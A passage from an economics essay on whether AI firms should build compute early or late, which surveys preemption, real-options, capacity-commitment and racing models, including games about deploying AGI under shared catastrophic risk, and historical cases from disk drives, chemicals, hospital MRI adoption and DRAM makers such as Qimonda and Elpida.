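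Economists call this result rent equalisation. The leader has the market to itself for ten years, but it pays so much to enter early that it ends up no richer than the follower. Starting late is therefore no handicap in this model. The race costs the leader over 40% of the profit it could have made by building in year 5.

Fudenberg and Tirole prove the result for two firms and show that it doesn't extend to larger numbers. The firms must also be identical. Weeds (2000) notes in a related model, in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, that a firm with more efficient technology would lead and earn strictly more. AI has at least four large builders, and they differ in their chips, customers and borrowing costs.

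The race also has to begin before building is attractive. If the opportunity in the table appeared suddenly in year 3, the first firm to react would make $38.2 billion and the other $23.4 billion. If both reacted at once, each would lose $14.7 billion. The jump in demand for AI after 2022 looks more like a sudden opportunity than a slow approach to year 1, so an early mover could have gained an advantage.

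Each firm in the example builds once, but AI firms add capacity every quarter. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that invest repeatedly in a growing market. In its model, preemption doesn't use up the firms' profits for a wide range of realistic parameter values. If demand is volatile enough, both firms invest at the same time, on the date that is best for society.

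### When both firms hold back

Rivalry can even make firms wait longer. In Weeds's model, two firms can each pay for a research project that would win a patent if it succeeded. The patent's value changes unpredictably, and either firm may make the discovery first. Once one firm starts, the other risks losing the prize at any moment, so it has less reason to wait and soon follows. The first firm's head start is therefore short. If it is short enough, both firms prefer to delay the race and start later than a firm without a rival would.

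Even without a rival, a firm in this model may wait a long time. It should invest once the project's expected value reaches β / (β − 1) times its cost, where

β = ½ − μ/σ² + √[(μ/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

Here μ is the expected growth rate of the prize, σ is its volatility and r is the interest rate. With growth of 2%, volatility of 25% and interest of 5%, the firm should wait until the project is worth about 3.2 times its cost. At a volatility of 35%, the multiple rises to 4.3.

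Weeds's guide for managers uses a numerical example to show how a rival affects the value of waiting. The projects cost 100 each and would only break even if started immediately, so all their value comes from being able to wait. With a 10% annual rate of discovery, the opportunities are worth 40 if a single firm holds them, but only 12 in total if two competitors split them, because one firm preempts the other. If the discovery rate is 50%, the competitors' total falls to 1. But if volatility rises to 35% and the discovery rate stays at 10%, both competitors wait, and their opportunities are worth 47 in total, compared with 51 for a single owner.

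Uncertainty about AI demand could slow the race if a leader expects its rivals to respond quickly and its lead to be brief. Cloud companies do watch each other's spending every quarter. But if customers find it costly to move their data and software, an early builder's advantage lasts longer, which strengthens the case for building before rivals do.

Waiting can also end badly. Steven Grenadier's 1996 model of property developers, which Weeds discusses, explains how a building boom can start while demand is falling. When demand is strong, neither of two landowners gains by building first, because the other would build immediately. If demand then weakens enough that the other would no longer follow, the first to build would have the new tenants to itself for a while. Both landowners rush to be first and overbuild in a declining market, even though neither misjudged demand. A late surge of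 data-centre orders could have the same cause, so it wouldn't necessarily be a sign of confidence.

### Choosing the size as well as the date

In the examples so far, the size of the data centre is fixed. *Strategic Capacity Investment Under Uncertainty* (Huisman and Kort, 2009; final version 2015) lets firms choose both the size and the date. Greater uncertainty then makes a firm without rivals build later but larger. With two firms, the first may build more than it would otherwise want, because a large first project makes the second firm enter later and build less. In a growing market, the second firm still enters eventually, once demand is large enough for both.

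*Entry deterrence by timing rather than overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and Huisman, 2019) finds that an incumbent facing a possible entrant invests earlier, and in a smaller amount, than it would without that threat. One likely reason is that a large expansion would lower the price of what the incumbent already sells. The hyperscalers are incumbents in cloud computing, so frequent additions to capacity may deter entrants more than one enormous project would. Annual capex figures don't distinguish building too early from building too much.

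A growing market can be a reason to wait. Lange and Teulings (2021) prove in *The option value of vacant land* that housing developers may rationally leave land empty because prospects are good. A building put up today can prevent a larger one later. The same reasoning applies to a data-centre site with room to grow, but much less to its chips, which the owner will replace within several years.

### A disaster that both sides would suffer

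A large enough danger might be expected to make everyone wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. Two players are deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are

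Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above

I / [(1 − 2S)π]

If I = 100, π = 0.8 and the follower gets no share of the prize, a player prefers to lead once the prize exceeds 125, however large D is. If D is 1,000, the leader expects to gain only if the prize exceeds 375. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At a prize of 250, for example, a player loses 100 on average by leading and 200 by following, so each player tries to lead. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 625 but leaves the lower one at 125, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

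The algebra compares leading now with letting the rival lead now, but a player might expect the rival to hold off. If the chance of safety stays at 80%, two players who never deploy get zero each, and either would lose 100 by deploying first. A large D then deters both, much as joint caution can be stable in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so a player should expect its rival to deploy.

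A better defence of the result is that safety improves over time in Tan's model, so leading eventually becomes profitable, and each player then wants to move just before the other. As in the table of building dates, this can bring deployment forward, even to dates when leading loses money, because following would lose more. But this defence works only if both players are ready to deploy at any moment.

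The catastrophe term also does not cancel if the players differ in safety. Tan emphasises the case of a player that believes it is safer than its rival, for which a larger D is a further reason to lead. Under the same formula, a larger D is a reason for a less safe player to hold back. At a prize of 250, a player with an 80% chance of deploying safely, facing a rival with a 90% chance, is indifferent between leading and following.

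The prize needed to make leading attractive also depends on how it is divided. It rises from 125 to 208 if the follower gets 20%, and to 625 if the follower gets 40%. Several firms have so far shared the revenue in the AI and cloud markets. Tan's result is about releasing a dangerous system, and it doesn't apply to the financial risk of an idle data centre, because a cost that only the leader bears doesn't cancel out.

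In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about shared danger. In their model, two firms each advance their technology until they choose to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

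If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop racing by the time the disaster rate reaches the proportional gain in profit from advancing a little further alone. A firm left racing alone would stop at that point, so either firm can stop and rely on the other to follow. In one of the paper's examples, advancing raises profit at a rate of 80% per period, while the disaster rate starts at 20% and grows at a rate of 40%. The firms stop by period 3.5. If the disaster rate starts at 40% instead, they stop by period 1.7.

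Danger deters these firms because when one holds back, it leads the other to do the same. In Tan's model, a player that waits today can still deploy tomorrow, so its restraint does not reassure rivals. AI labs can also resume after a pause, and Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their limit no longer holds in that case. Rivals' threats to resume could then prolong the race or support an earlier stop.

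If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, endless racing can become an equilibrium, although there are still equilibria in which both firms stop. In the paper's main example, the delay has to be very long. Disaster would strike after an average of one period of racing, but endless racing can be an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive.

Distrust does more damage. If each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and trust is low enough, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. Faster news can make matters worse, because each firm may prefer to keep going until it has seen the other stop. In the same example, if each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, neither ever stops when news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods on average. With faster or slower news, two willing firms may both stop.

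The paper's last result partly restores Tan's pessimism. If the danger remains after firms stop, their restraint depends on how fast the risk is growing relative to its existing level plus the interest rate. If the interest rate is 10% and the yearly disaster risk rises by five percentage points per period, firms facing an existing risk of 10% stop once a further advance would add less than 25% to profit. At an existing risk of 40%, they continue until the gain falls below 10%, because they have less expected future profit to lose.

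### Queues for power and chips

In most of these models, a firm can build as soon as it decides to, but real firms have to join a queue. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia's large cluster of data centres, said that the biggest new sites could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Microsoft's Amy Hood noted that chips have relatively short lead times.

Sequoia's point that rivals use up scarce land, power and generators is about these queues. A queue matters to the decision only to the extent that joining it later means a longer wait. The first data centre costs $100 billion. If ordering it a year later adds two more years to delivery, and the firm pays on delivery, the value of waiting falls from $36.4 billion to $30.1 billion, which is still more than the $20 billion from building now. The lost time alone would justify building now only if the total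 delay exceeded seven years.

Queues do more harm when customers leave in the meantime. If the same three-year delay also reduces the good outcome from $180 billion to $150 billion, waiting is worth $18.8 billion and the firm should build now.

The firm might instead pay to hold its place in the queue. Suppose a non-refundable $5 billion secures the site and the grid connection, so the firm can still build promptly after good news. Waiting is then worth $31.4 billion, more than building now or joining the queue later. But every reservation makes the queue longer for other firms, which gives them a reason to reserve too. Some of the power requested in such a queue will never be used.

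A reservation preserves the option to wait only if the firm can cancel it cheaply. Binding purchase commitments secure supply, but the firm must pay even if demand is lower than expected. Since most of the cost is equipment, a firm can secure land and power years ahead and decide on most of its spending much later.

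## Whether an early lead in capacity grows or shrinks

A firm that waits will usually own less capacity than a rival that built early. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model of timing, lagging does not hurt the follower, because the leader pays so much for its head start. But each firm in that model builds only once. When firms keep building, the follower may catch up, stay the same distance behind or fall further back. If the leader invests more than the follower and the gap grows, economists call this increasing dominance.

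### Sunk capacity as a commitment

Suppose two cloud companies, A and B, sell identical compute. Each gigawatt earns $20 billion a year minus $1 billion for every gigawatt the two firms have in use, so with 8 in use, a gigawatt earns $12 billion. It costs $6 billion a year in capital and $2 billion a year to run (the numbers are invented). If the firms build at the same time, each does best to build 4 gigawatts and makes a profit of $16 billion a year.

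If A builds first, it does best to build 6. B then does best to build only 3, because a larger addition would lower the price too much. A makes $18 billion a year and B makes $9 billion, although the firms differ only in who built first.

B builds only 3 gigawatts because it expects A to keep all 6 of its own running. A's sixth gigawatt then raises A's revenue from $60 billion to $66 billion. That $6 billion gain is less than the gigawatt's full cost of $8 billion, so A would not build it if it could choose again. But A has already spent the capital, and running the gigawatt costs only $2 billion, so A keeps it running. If A could get its capital back, it would shrink, B would build more, and both would end up at 4 gigawatts.

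The economist Avinash Dixit worked out this logic in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979), which argues that what an established firm does before a rival enters can change what the rival expects to happen afterwards. Michael Spence had argued in 1977 that a firm could deter entry with capacity it left idle. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit traced Spence's result to a threat the firm would not carry out. If A had 9 gigawatts and B entered anyway, A would do best to run 8, so the ninth would not deter B. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, found that idle capacity can still have a role when firms choose their capacity first and then compete on price.

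Whether A can keep B out depends on B's fixed costs, such as the cost of developing its software. If A built the 6 gigawatts it would choose without a rival, B could make at most $9 billion a year before fixed costs. If those costs are above $9 billion, B stays out anyway. If they are between $4 billion and $9 billion, A can keep B out by building more, up to 8 gigawatts. This costs A little, since without a rival it makes $36 billion a year with 6 gigawatts and $35 billion with 7. If B's fixed costs are below $4 billion, A can't credibly keep it out and does better to accommodate it. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare credit Bain (1956) with distinguishing these three cases, known as blockaded, deterred and accommodated entry.

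The example assumes identical products. Dixit (1979), in *A Model of Duopoly Suggesting a Theory of Entry Barriers*, showed that entry is easier when one firm's sales have less effect on the other's price. But entry is harder if customers prefer the established firm's product.

Real firms also build gradually. Spence in 1979, and Fudenberg and Tirole in 1983, studied firms that can add capacity only at a limited speed and can't remove it. Suppose A and B both care mainly about long-run profits and can each add one gigawatt a year, and A starts three years earlier. Both stop when A reaches 6 gigawatts and B reaches 3. If A starts only one year earlier, A stops at about 4.7 gigawatts and makes $17.1 billion a year, while B stops at about 3.7 gigawatts and makes $13.4 billion a year. In both cases, A's lead is permanent but doesn't grow.

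A late entrant can also commit itself to a market by building capacity. In Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, both firms have fixed costs that they can avoid by shutting down, and the market may be too small for both to cover those costs. An entrant that pays for a lot of capacity must expect to stay, so the incumbent does better to leave. To prevent this, the incumbent typically has to build less than it otherwise would. A rich latecomer to AI might therefore drive out a weaker firm that started earlier, at least if demand were too small for both.

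### When the follower gives up

The gap grows only if being behind leads the follower to invest less. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in 1987 how this can happen in a race with several steps, where luck affects how fast each firm advances.

A simple version uses the Tullock contest, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose the first firm to win two rounds gets a $100 billion prize, and the firms choose their spending again each round.

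| Rounds won | Leader spends, $ billion | Follower spends, $ billion | Follower's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 50% |
| 1–0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 12.5% |
| 1–1 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

(At 0–0 and 1–1 there is no leader, and the firms spend the same.)

At 1–1, the next round decides the race. Each firm spends $25 billion for an even chance at $100 billion, so its position is worth $25 billion on average. At 1–0, the leader gets $100 billion if it wins the next round and a position worth $25 billion if it loses, so it has $75 billion at stake. The follower has only $25 billion at stake, because winning would bring it level but it would still have to pay for another expensive round. The leader therefore spends three times as much as the follower.

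If each round is instead an all-pay auction, where the higher spender always wins, the follower gives up. Two level firms would on average spend as much between them as the prize is worth, so the follower would gain nothing by catching up. One early success therefore decides the race, even though the firms began equally strong.

A follower loses less by giving up if second place is also profitable. If the winner gets $60 billion and the loser $40 billion, the leader still outspends the follower by three to one, but both spend only a fifth as much as before. The follower can expect to make slightly more than $40 billion, so it will probably stay in business even though it loses the race.

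*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that an arbitrarily small head start can sometimes keep rivals out. If the leader can see the follower speed up and can respond in time, the follower can't win and has no reason to spend anything. The leader can then work at the pace of a monopolist.

The result depends on whether the follower can leapfrog, which means passing the leader without first drawing level. It might do this through a lucky discovery, or by speeding up before the leader notices. Suppose a follower trailing 1–0 would, on winning the next round, have a 50% chance of taking the prize at once. Its stake then rises from $25 billion to $62.5 billion, and it spends about 70% as much as the leader. Its chance of winning the prize rises from 12.5% to 31%.

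In AI, a better training method could let a lagging developer overtake the leader, while a more efficient chip helps a laggard less if the leader can buy it too. A company can also hide a new method from rivals more easily than a gigawatt data centre, so a race to improve methods should leave more room for leapfrogging than a race to build data centres.

### Capacity that wears out

Much of the AI buildout consists of short-lived servers, which seems to help laggards. If a quarter of A's capacity wore out each year and A replaced none of it, its 6 gigawatts would shrink to about 3.4 after two years. New capacity would then cost A as much as it costs B, so a lead based on past investment should disappear as the servers wear out.

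Besanko and Doraszelski (2004), in *Capacity Dynamics and Endogenous Asymmetries In Firm Size*, found that depreciation can make identical firms unequal. In their model, two such firms decide each period how much to invest in capacity. Investment may fail, and existing capacity may wear out. If the firms compete on price and capacity wears out quickly, one becomes dominant and the other ends up small. If they compete in quantities, meaning that each decides how much to sell and the price adjusts, they end up at similar sizes.

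Chen (2009), in *The effects of mergers with dynamic capacity accumulation*, sets out the mechanics in an extension to three firms. A firm that spends x gains one step of capacity, before any depreciation, with probability

αx / (1 + αx)

where α measures how effective investment is. Each extra dollar therefore adds less to the chance of success. A firm also risks losing a step to wear, with a probability of 10% in the main example. It can produce more than its capacity allows, but at a steeply rising cost.

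All three firms in Chen's model invest heavily while none is large. Once one reaches 25 units of capacity, the others stop investing. The most common outcome, which occurs about a third of the time, is one firm with 25 units and two with 5 each. The firms have the same technology and costs, so luck determines which one wins.

When firms sell nearly identical products and compete on price, those with spare capacity undercut one another until little profit remains. A follower that almost catches up with the leader creates a glut that hurts both, so it may do better to stay small. When firms compete on quantity instead, they don't undercut each other this way, and the follower has more reason to grow.

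*Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) studies how firms cut capacity after such a race. In the model, firms add capacity in large blocks that cost 72 each on average, and in some versions they can sell a block for 24.

| Products | Can firms sell capacity? | Chance of losing a block each period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | Yes | 0 | Race, then 3 blocks against 1 |
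| Nearly identical | No | 0 | No race, eventually 3 blocks each |
| Nearly identical | No | 10% | Race |
| Fairly different | Yes | 0 | No race, 3 blocks each |
| Fairly different | Yes | 20% | Race |

In the first row, the firms keep building as long as they are close in size. Their combined capacity peaks at slightly more than 6 blocks and later settles at about 4. The smaller firm cuts back first because doing so raises its profit. With 4 blocks against the leader's 5, it earns 3.50 per period, and cutting to 2 blocks raises that to 5.96. The leader can then cut from 5 blocks to 3 and raise its own profit from 14.55 to 20.13.

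If firms can't sell capacity and it never wears out, neither races, because the glut would be permanent. If they can recover some of their capital, both are more willing to race, since the loser can retreat. This reverses the usual lesson about commitment. In the example with A and B, A's lead depended on its being unable to recover its capital. The results differ because B could only respond to capacity that A had already built, whereas these firms start level and can both keep adding.

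Like resale, depreciation makes the firms compete harder at the start, because it removes the loser's capacity whether or not anyone wants to buy it. It can also slow the retreat, because the leader keeps some extra capacity in case depreciation brings it back down to the follower's level.

A lead can also emerge in a slump. If demand collapses and leaves each firm with 9 blocks, neither wants to be the first to shrink. In the version where firms can sell capacity and it doesn't wear out, each has only about a 7% chance of selling a block in any period. But once one firm sells a block, it almost certainly sells another in the next period, and the other firm becomes the leader.

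The more distinct the products are, the faster capacity has to wear out for one firm to dominate. Near that threshold, the firms' expectations can decide the outcome. If they believe the market can support two profitable companies, they build cautiously and both stay profitable. If they believe it can't, they race and one becomes nearly a monopolist, so talk of a winner-take-all market could make that outcome more likely.

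AI chips appear to wear out fast enough for such a race. In the 2010 model, a firm with 3 blocks of capacity and a 10% chance of losing one each year loses about 3% of its capacity a year on average. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses value much faster, at 25% a year. The comparison is rough, because an old chip that has lost value can still do useful work. Luck should also matter less to a hyperscaler that builds dozens of sites than to a firm that builds one block at a time.

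### When spending raises quality

The discussion so far has covered only investment that adds capacity. Investment can also improve the product, for example when an AI lab uses more compute to train a better model. The economist John Sutton developed a theory of such spending in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. He distinguished the set-up cost that every entrant must pay from endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising and research, which firms choose to incur.

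A larger market has room for more firms if they pay only a set-up cost. But if firms can attract customers by spending more on quality, a larger market also makes that spending more worthwhile, so existing firms raise their budgets and a newcomer has to match them. The market can therefore grow without limit and still have only a few large firms.

The Tullock contest can illustrate the difference, although it isn't Sutton's model. Suppose each firm pays $10 billion to enter and then chooses how much to spend on quality. Firms keep entering as long as all of them can cover the entry cost. Decisiveness, the exponent r from the earlier contest, measures how strongly spending affects market share.

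| Decisiveness (r) | Firms in a market worth $1,000 billion | Firms in a market worth $10,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 31 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 4 |

When r is zero, quality spending wins no customers and the number of firms grows with the market. The market has room for only four firms at either size when r is 1.25, and each spends about $234 billion on quality in the smaller market and $2,344 billion in the larger one. If a fifth firm entered, all five would have nothing left after their quality spending, so none could cover the entry cost.

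Sutton's theory concerns how many firms can survive, not which ones, so a laggard that can pay for a product as good as the leaders' may replace one of them. A firm that stays well behind in quality will find it harder to survive, because market growth doesn't make its position safer. In later work, Sutton stressed that spending on one kind of product may do little to win customers for another. If law firms, hospitals and programmers want different AI models, the market has room for more developers than if one general model suits everyone best.

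The theory applies better to training than to serving users. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so a firm with more users can afford to spend more on it. The chips used to serve users are closer to ordinary capacity, because a firm needs more of them as its business grows. Capital spending figures combine the two, and a company that builds mainly to serve existing demand does not necessarily raise the quality its rivals have to match.

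The three largest cloud firms have lost little of their combined market share since 2021, even though the market has grown rapidly, which is what Sutton's theory would predict. But ordinary economies of scale and the cost of switching suppliers could also have kept the market concentrated.

### Which assumptions fit AI compute

The models' predictions about the laggard differ largely because their assumptions do. The table shows how each assumption affects a laggard's prospects under the four mechanisms.

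| Assumption | Sunk capacity | Race in steps | Capacity that wears out | Spending on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments lose value quickly | Helps | Helps, if past steps lose their value | Hurts, if products are similar | Helps it rejoin |
| Owners can resell or rent out capacity | Helps | Little effect | Hurts, by encouraging a race | Lowers the cost of entry |
| Knowledge spreads | Not in the model | Helps | Not in the model | Helps |
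| Firms sell the same product | Hurts | Hurts, if only the winner is paid | Hurts | Hurts |

The assumption of rapid wear fits chips but not buildings or grid connections. The argument about sunk capacity therefore applies best to sites and power, which are the smaller part of the spending. Firms competing in chips have to keep renewing their position, more like the firms in Besanko and Doraszelski's model.

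Firms can rent AI compute, which weakens the commitment that comes from owning it. Suppose A could rent out its gigawatts in a separate market for $8 billion a year each. Using a gigawatt itself would then cost A $8 billion in lost rent, the same as a new gigawatt costs B. A would have no special reason to produce more, and each firm would use 4 gigawatts to compete with the other. B could also rent capacity instead of building it.

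It is less clear how much firms could recover by renting out capacity in a downturn, when many owners would be looking for customers at once. Long contracts can preserve a cloud company's lead after the original chips are gone, and they commit customers that a laggard might have won. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft, for example, runs until 2033, which is longer than the six-year accounting life of a typical server.

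Knowledge about AI models spreads, and Goswami observes that freely downloadable models tend to match the frontier within about six months, which suggests that a lead in model quality is short. In the two-round race, a follower that copied the leader's first success would draw level at 1–1. But six months may be long enough to sign customers, and if AI systems can speed up AI research, a short lead could help a developer take the next step sooner. How much of a lead remains after copying is among the most disputed points.

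Whether firms sell the same product is also disputed. An hour on a given Nvidia chip is much the same from any supplier, but the large clouds bundle it with software, security and data storage that customers find hard to move. AI models differ too, and many businesses use several. On the evidence so far, raw compute is closer to the nearly identical products that Besanko and colleagues study, while full cloud services are closer to the more distinct ones.

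The capacity models also hold demand fixed, the assumption that fits AI worst. In a fixed market, a follower that adds capacity soon lowers the price for everyone. As long as demand for cloud computing exceeds supply, a laggard can sell whatever it builds without starting a price war. Amazon has spent the most and still lost share, so cloud computing as a whole doesn't show increasing dominance. But if supply overtakes demand, firms will have to compete harder on price, which will weaken a laggard with little to distinguish its product.

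## What happened to late investors in earlier industries

Theoretical predictions about laggards differ, but several industries have already been through investment races. The obvious test is to compare how early and late investors fared, though this comparison is easy to get wrong.

Suppose that 90% of well-run firms and 50% of badly run firms survive, regardless of when they invest. Of 100 well-run firms, 80 invest early. Of 100 badly run firms, only 20 do, because banks won't lend to the rest. Then 82 of the 100 early investors survive, compared with 58 of the 100 late ones. Timing makes no difference in this example, but investing late looks dangerous because of reverse causation, in which weak firms are late because they are weak.

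*Why the Strong May Be Late* (2007) describes Richard Makadok's argument that strong firms can enter a market late because they are better able to wait until demand is clearer. EMI was the first company to sell CAT scanners, which build up images of the body from X-rays. General Electric overtook it in 1977, and EMI left the market by 1979. General Electric's success may have come from its strength rather than from good timing.

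Studying only the firms that lasted introduces survivorship bias, which can make either early or late investment look safer than it was.

### The pioneers that earlier studies missed

By the early 1990s, many researchers believed that the first firm in a market gained a lasting advantage. Much of the evidence came from PIMS, a database in which pioneers had an average market share of 29%. But PIMS covered only surviving businesses and relied on them to report whether they had been pioneers, and more than half said they had.

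Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead used articles and books written while each market was forming. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell the product, and they traced 50 kinds of product, 36 in enough detail for statistics. In those 36, 47% of the pioneers had stopped selling the product under their original brand. The pioneers' average market share was 10% counting failures as zero and 19% among survivors alone, so leaving out the failures nearly doubled the apparent benefit of being first.

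The table compares the pioneers with the early leaders, meaning the firms with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers. In markets that began after the Second World War, the gap was five years. The table shows that a firm could enter late and still lead for decades. This doesn't prove that entering late improves a firm's chances. A firm counts as an early leader only if it succeeded, so the table leaves out late entrants that failed.

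The finding about pioneers is more reliable, because two of the three groups of products, markets with long-lasting leaders and markets with famous pioneers, favoured them. But Golder and Tellis measured market share, not profit, so a pioneer that made good money for several years and then left still counts as a failure.

One possible explanation for the early leaders' success is that they committed large resources once they saw an opportunity. These firms started late but spent heavily, so their success does not support keeping a company's budget low for years.

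*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* compares 36 product categories and finds that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in those where later versions of the technology were much better. Later versions of computer hardware have usually been much better.

### Late and never in disk drives

As the standard hard disk shrank from 14 inches to 2.5, manufacturers had to decide several times whether to adopt the new size. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) found that only about half of the established makers ever adopted the next size. Those that did were about two years behind the new entrants.

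To find out why, Igami studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. He first used prices and sales to estimate how far the new drives displaced the old ones, and how much a firm could earn with a given number of rivals. He then estimated the adoption costs that best fit when firms adopted the new drives, entered the market or left it. Finally, he removed one motive at a time from the resulting model to see how the delay changed.

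The delay here is the gap between the percentages of entrants and established firms that had adopted, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Scenario | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Estimated model | 10.3 |
| Established firms ignore lost sales of their old drives | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore their own effect on rivals | 16.5 |
| Established firms and entrants face the same adoption cost | 51.7 |

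About half of the delay came from cannibalisation, meaning lost sales of a firm's own older product. The published version, Igami (2017), puts the share at 57% or more. The wish to get in before rivals narrowed the gap, which would have been 59% wider without it.

The established firms were late mainly because they had an existing business to protect, not because they were weak. Their estimated cost of adopting the new drives was less than half that of the entrants, although the entrants' figure also includes the cost of setting up a business, most of which entrants could recover if they left.

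Established firms that adopted the new size two years late could still survive. The number of established firms making both sizes peaked at seven, and four were left in 1998. The number of entrants peaked at ten, and three were left. But no firm that made only the old size was still in the market by 1998.

Firms also had limited time to catch up. In the model, an established firm's chance of adopting the new drives in a given year rose to 37% by 1988 and then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making them, and another would have earned too little to cover the cost of entry. A firm that had missed the opportunity was usually right to give up on the new drives, even though it had few prospects with the old product.

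Igami assumes that firms foresaw demand and production costs perfectly, so his results can't measure the option value of waiting. He also gives no margins of error for the adoption costs.

### Whether building first kept rivals out

The theory of commitment predicts that building capacity early discourages rivals. If this effect exists, it should be visible in the chemical industry, because chemical plants are expensive and hard to use for anything else, and buyers often care little about who made the product.

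*Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries* (Gilbert and Lieberman, 1987) examined investment in 24 chemical products. When one firm invested, its rivals became less likely to expand, but only for a while. Large firms tended to keep their market shares, and smaller firms tended to invest at the same time as their rivals. Gilbert and Lieberman concluded that building first mostly helped firms take turns, which made them less likely to add the same capacity twice, but didn't produce a lasting gain in share.

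This probably understates deterrence somewhat. Good news about demand makes all firms want to build at once, and if the data miss that news, it partly hides how much one firm's plant deters others from building. Still, a large permanent effect should have appeared in the market shares.

Firms also rarely built spare plants to keep newcomers out. In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, a study of 38 chemical products, Lieberman (1987) found that established firms and entrants invested in much the same way. Lieberman also found, in *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (1987), which covers 39 products, that established firms in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer arrived but cut back to make room when another established firm expanded. A latecomer to a market with a few large suppliers may therefore face a harsher response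 than those suppliers give one another.

Hospitals provide a different kind of test because each usually competes with a few others nearby. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, Schmidt-Dengler (2006) studied when American hospitals bought MRI scanners. He compared hospitals in markets with different levels of demand and competition, estimated the profits and costs that would explain their timing, and simulated what they would have done under other conditions.

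Competition greatly changed both when hospitals invested and how much they profited. Most of the change came from business stealing, in which one hospital's gain in profit was another's loss. Preemption had a measurable effect but accounted for a small part of the change. Rivalry can therefore affect an investment a lot even when there isn't much of a race to be first.

A scanner costs much less than a data centre campus, and one hospital's order doesn't put the next hospital years back in a queue for electricity, so preemption could well matter more in AI. But the evidence from chemicals and hospitals doesn't support the idea that investing first normally shuts out later investors.

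### Memory chips

The memory chip industry looks the most like AI compute of the earlier industries. Its factories cost billions of dollars, competing firms sell nearly identical products, and the equipment soon becomes obsolete. Its main product is DRAM, a computer's working memory.

American firms led the memory chip industry until about 1980, when Japanese firms overtook them. Korean firms overtook the Japanese in the 1990s. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) explains these changes by comparing chips with steel. A steel mill lasted for decades, so nineteenth-century British steelmakers were stuck with old plants while German latecomers built larger, more modern ones. Chips changed generation every three or four years, and each time leaders and latecomers alike had to replace their equipment, so neither had much of a built-in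 advantage. The Japanese and later the Koreans won by investing aggressively and bringing new factories up to full output quickly.

Pausing investment was risky in the semiconductor industry. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) describes how American firms cut investment during the slumps of the 1970s while their Japanese rivals kept building and gained market share. Producers made most of their money early in each generation of chips. A 4-megabit chip cost about $40 when the leaders began making it in volume and about $2 four years later. A late producer had to sell at the low price while it was still learning to make the chip cheaply.

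Intel couldn't match Japanese costs and left the DRAM market in the 1980s. But it had created the microprocessor in 1971 and, as Shin notes, still led the microprocessor market more than forty years later. A firm can lose a capacity race and still do very well if it has another business to turn to.

The race that began in 2006, which the press called a chicken game, was more destructive. A shortage of DRAM led producers to borrow money to expand, and most were still adding capacity in 2007 even as their losses grew. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that prices fell more than 80% in two years, to below cost. According to Lee, the industry lost $8 billion in the first three quarters of 2008.

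Qimonda, a German company 77.5% owned by Infineon, was the first large producer to fail. It filed for insolvency on 23 January 2009, after Infineon, the state of Saxony and Portugal failed to complete a €325 million rescue, according to Infineon's *Qimonda commences insolvency proceedings* (2009).

High costs seem to have hurt Qimonda more than late investment did. In mid-2008 it had €630 million in cash, far more than its Taiwanese rivals, but an analyst quoted by Evertiq, an electronics news site, said that its high costs must have made it use up the money faster. Qimonda was also introducing what Silicon Semiconductor called a promising new technology when it lost access to finance. It might have had a better chance if its costs had been lower when prices fell, whenever it had invested.

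Elpida, Japan's only specialist DRAM producer, survived that slump with a government-backed rescue. In the year to March 2011 it had record revenue of ¥514 billion but made a net profit of only ¥2.1 billion and still owed ¥337 billion, according to The Shashi's *Filing for corporate reorganisation and the sale to Micron Technology (2012)*. Prices then fell again. Kageyama (2012) reported that Elpida filed for bankruptcy on 27 February 2012 with debts of ¥448 billion (about $5.5 billion) and blamed falling prices, competition from Samsung and floods in Thailand that had reduced demand.

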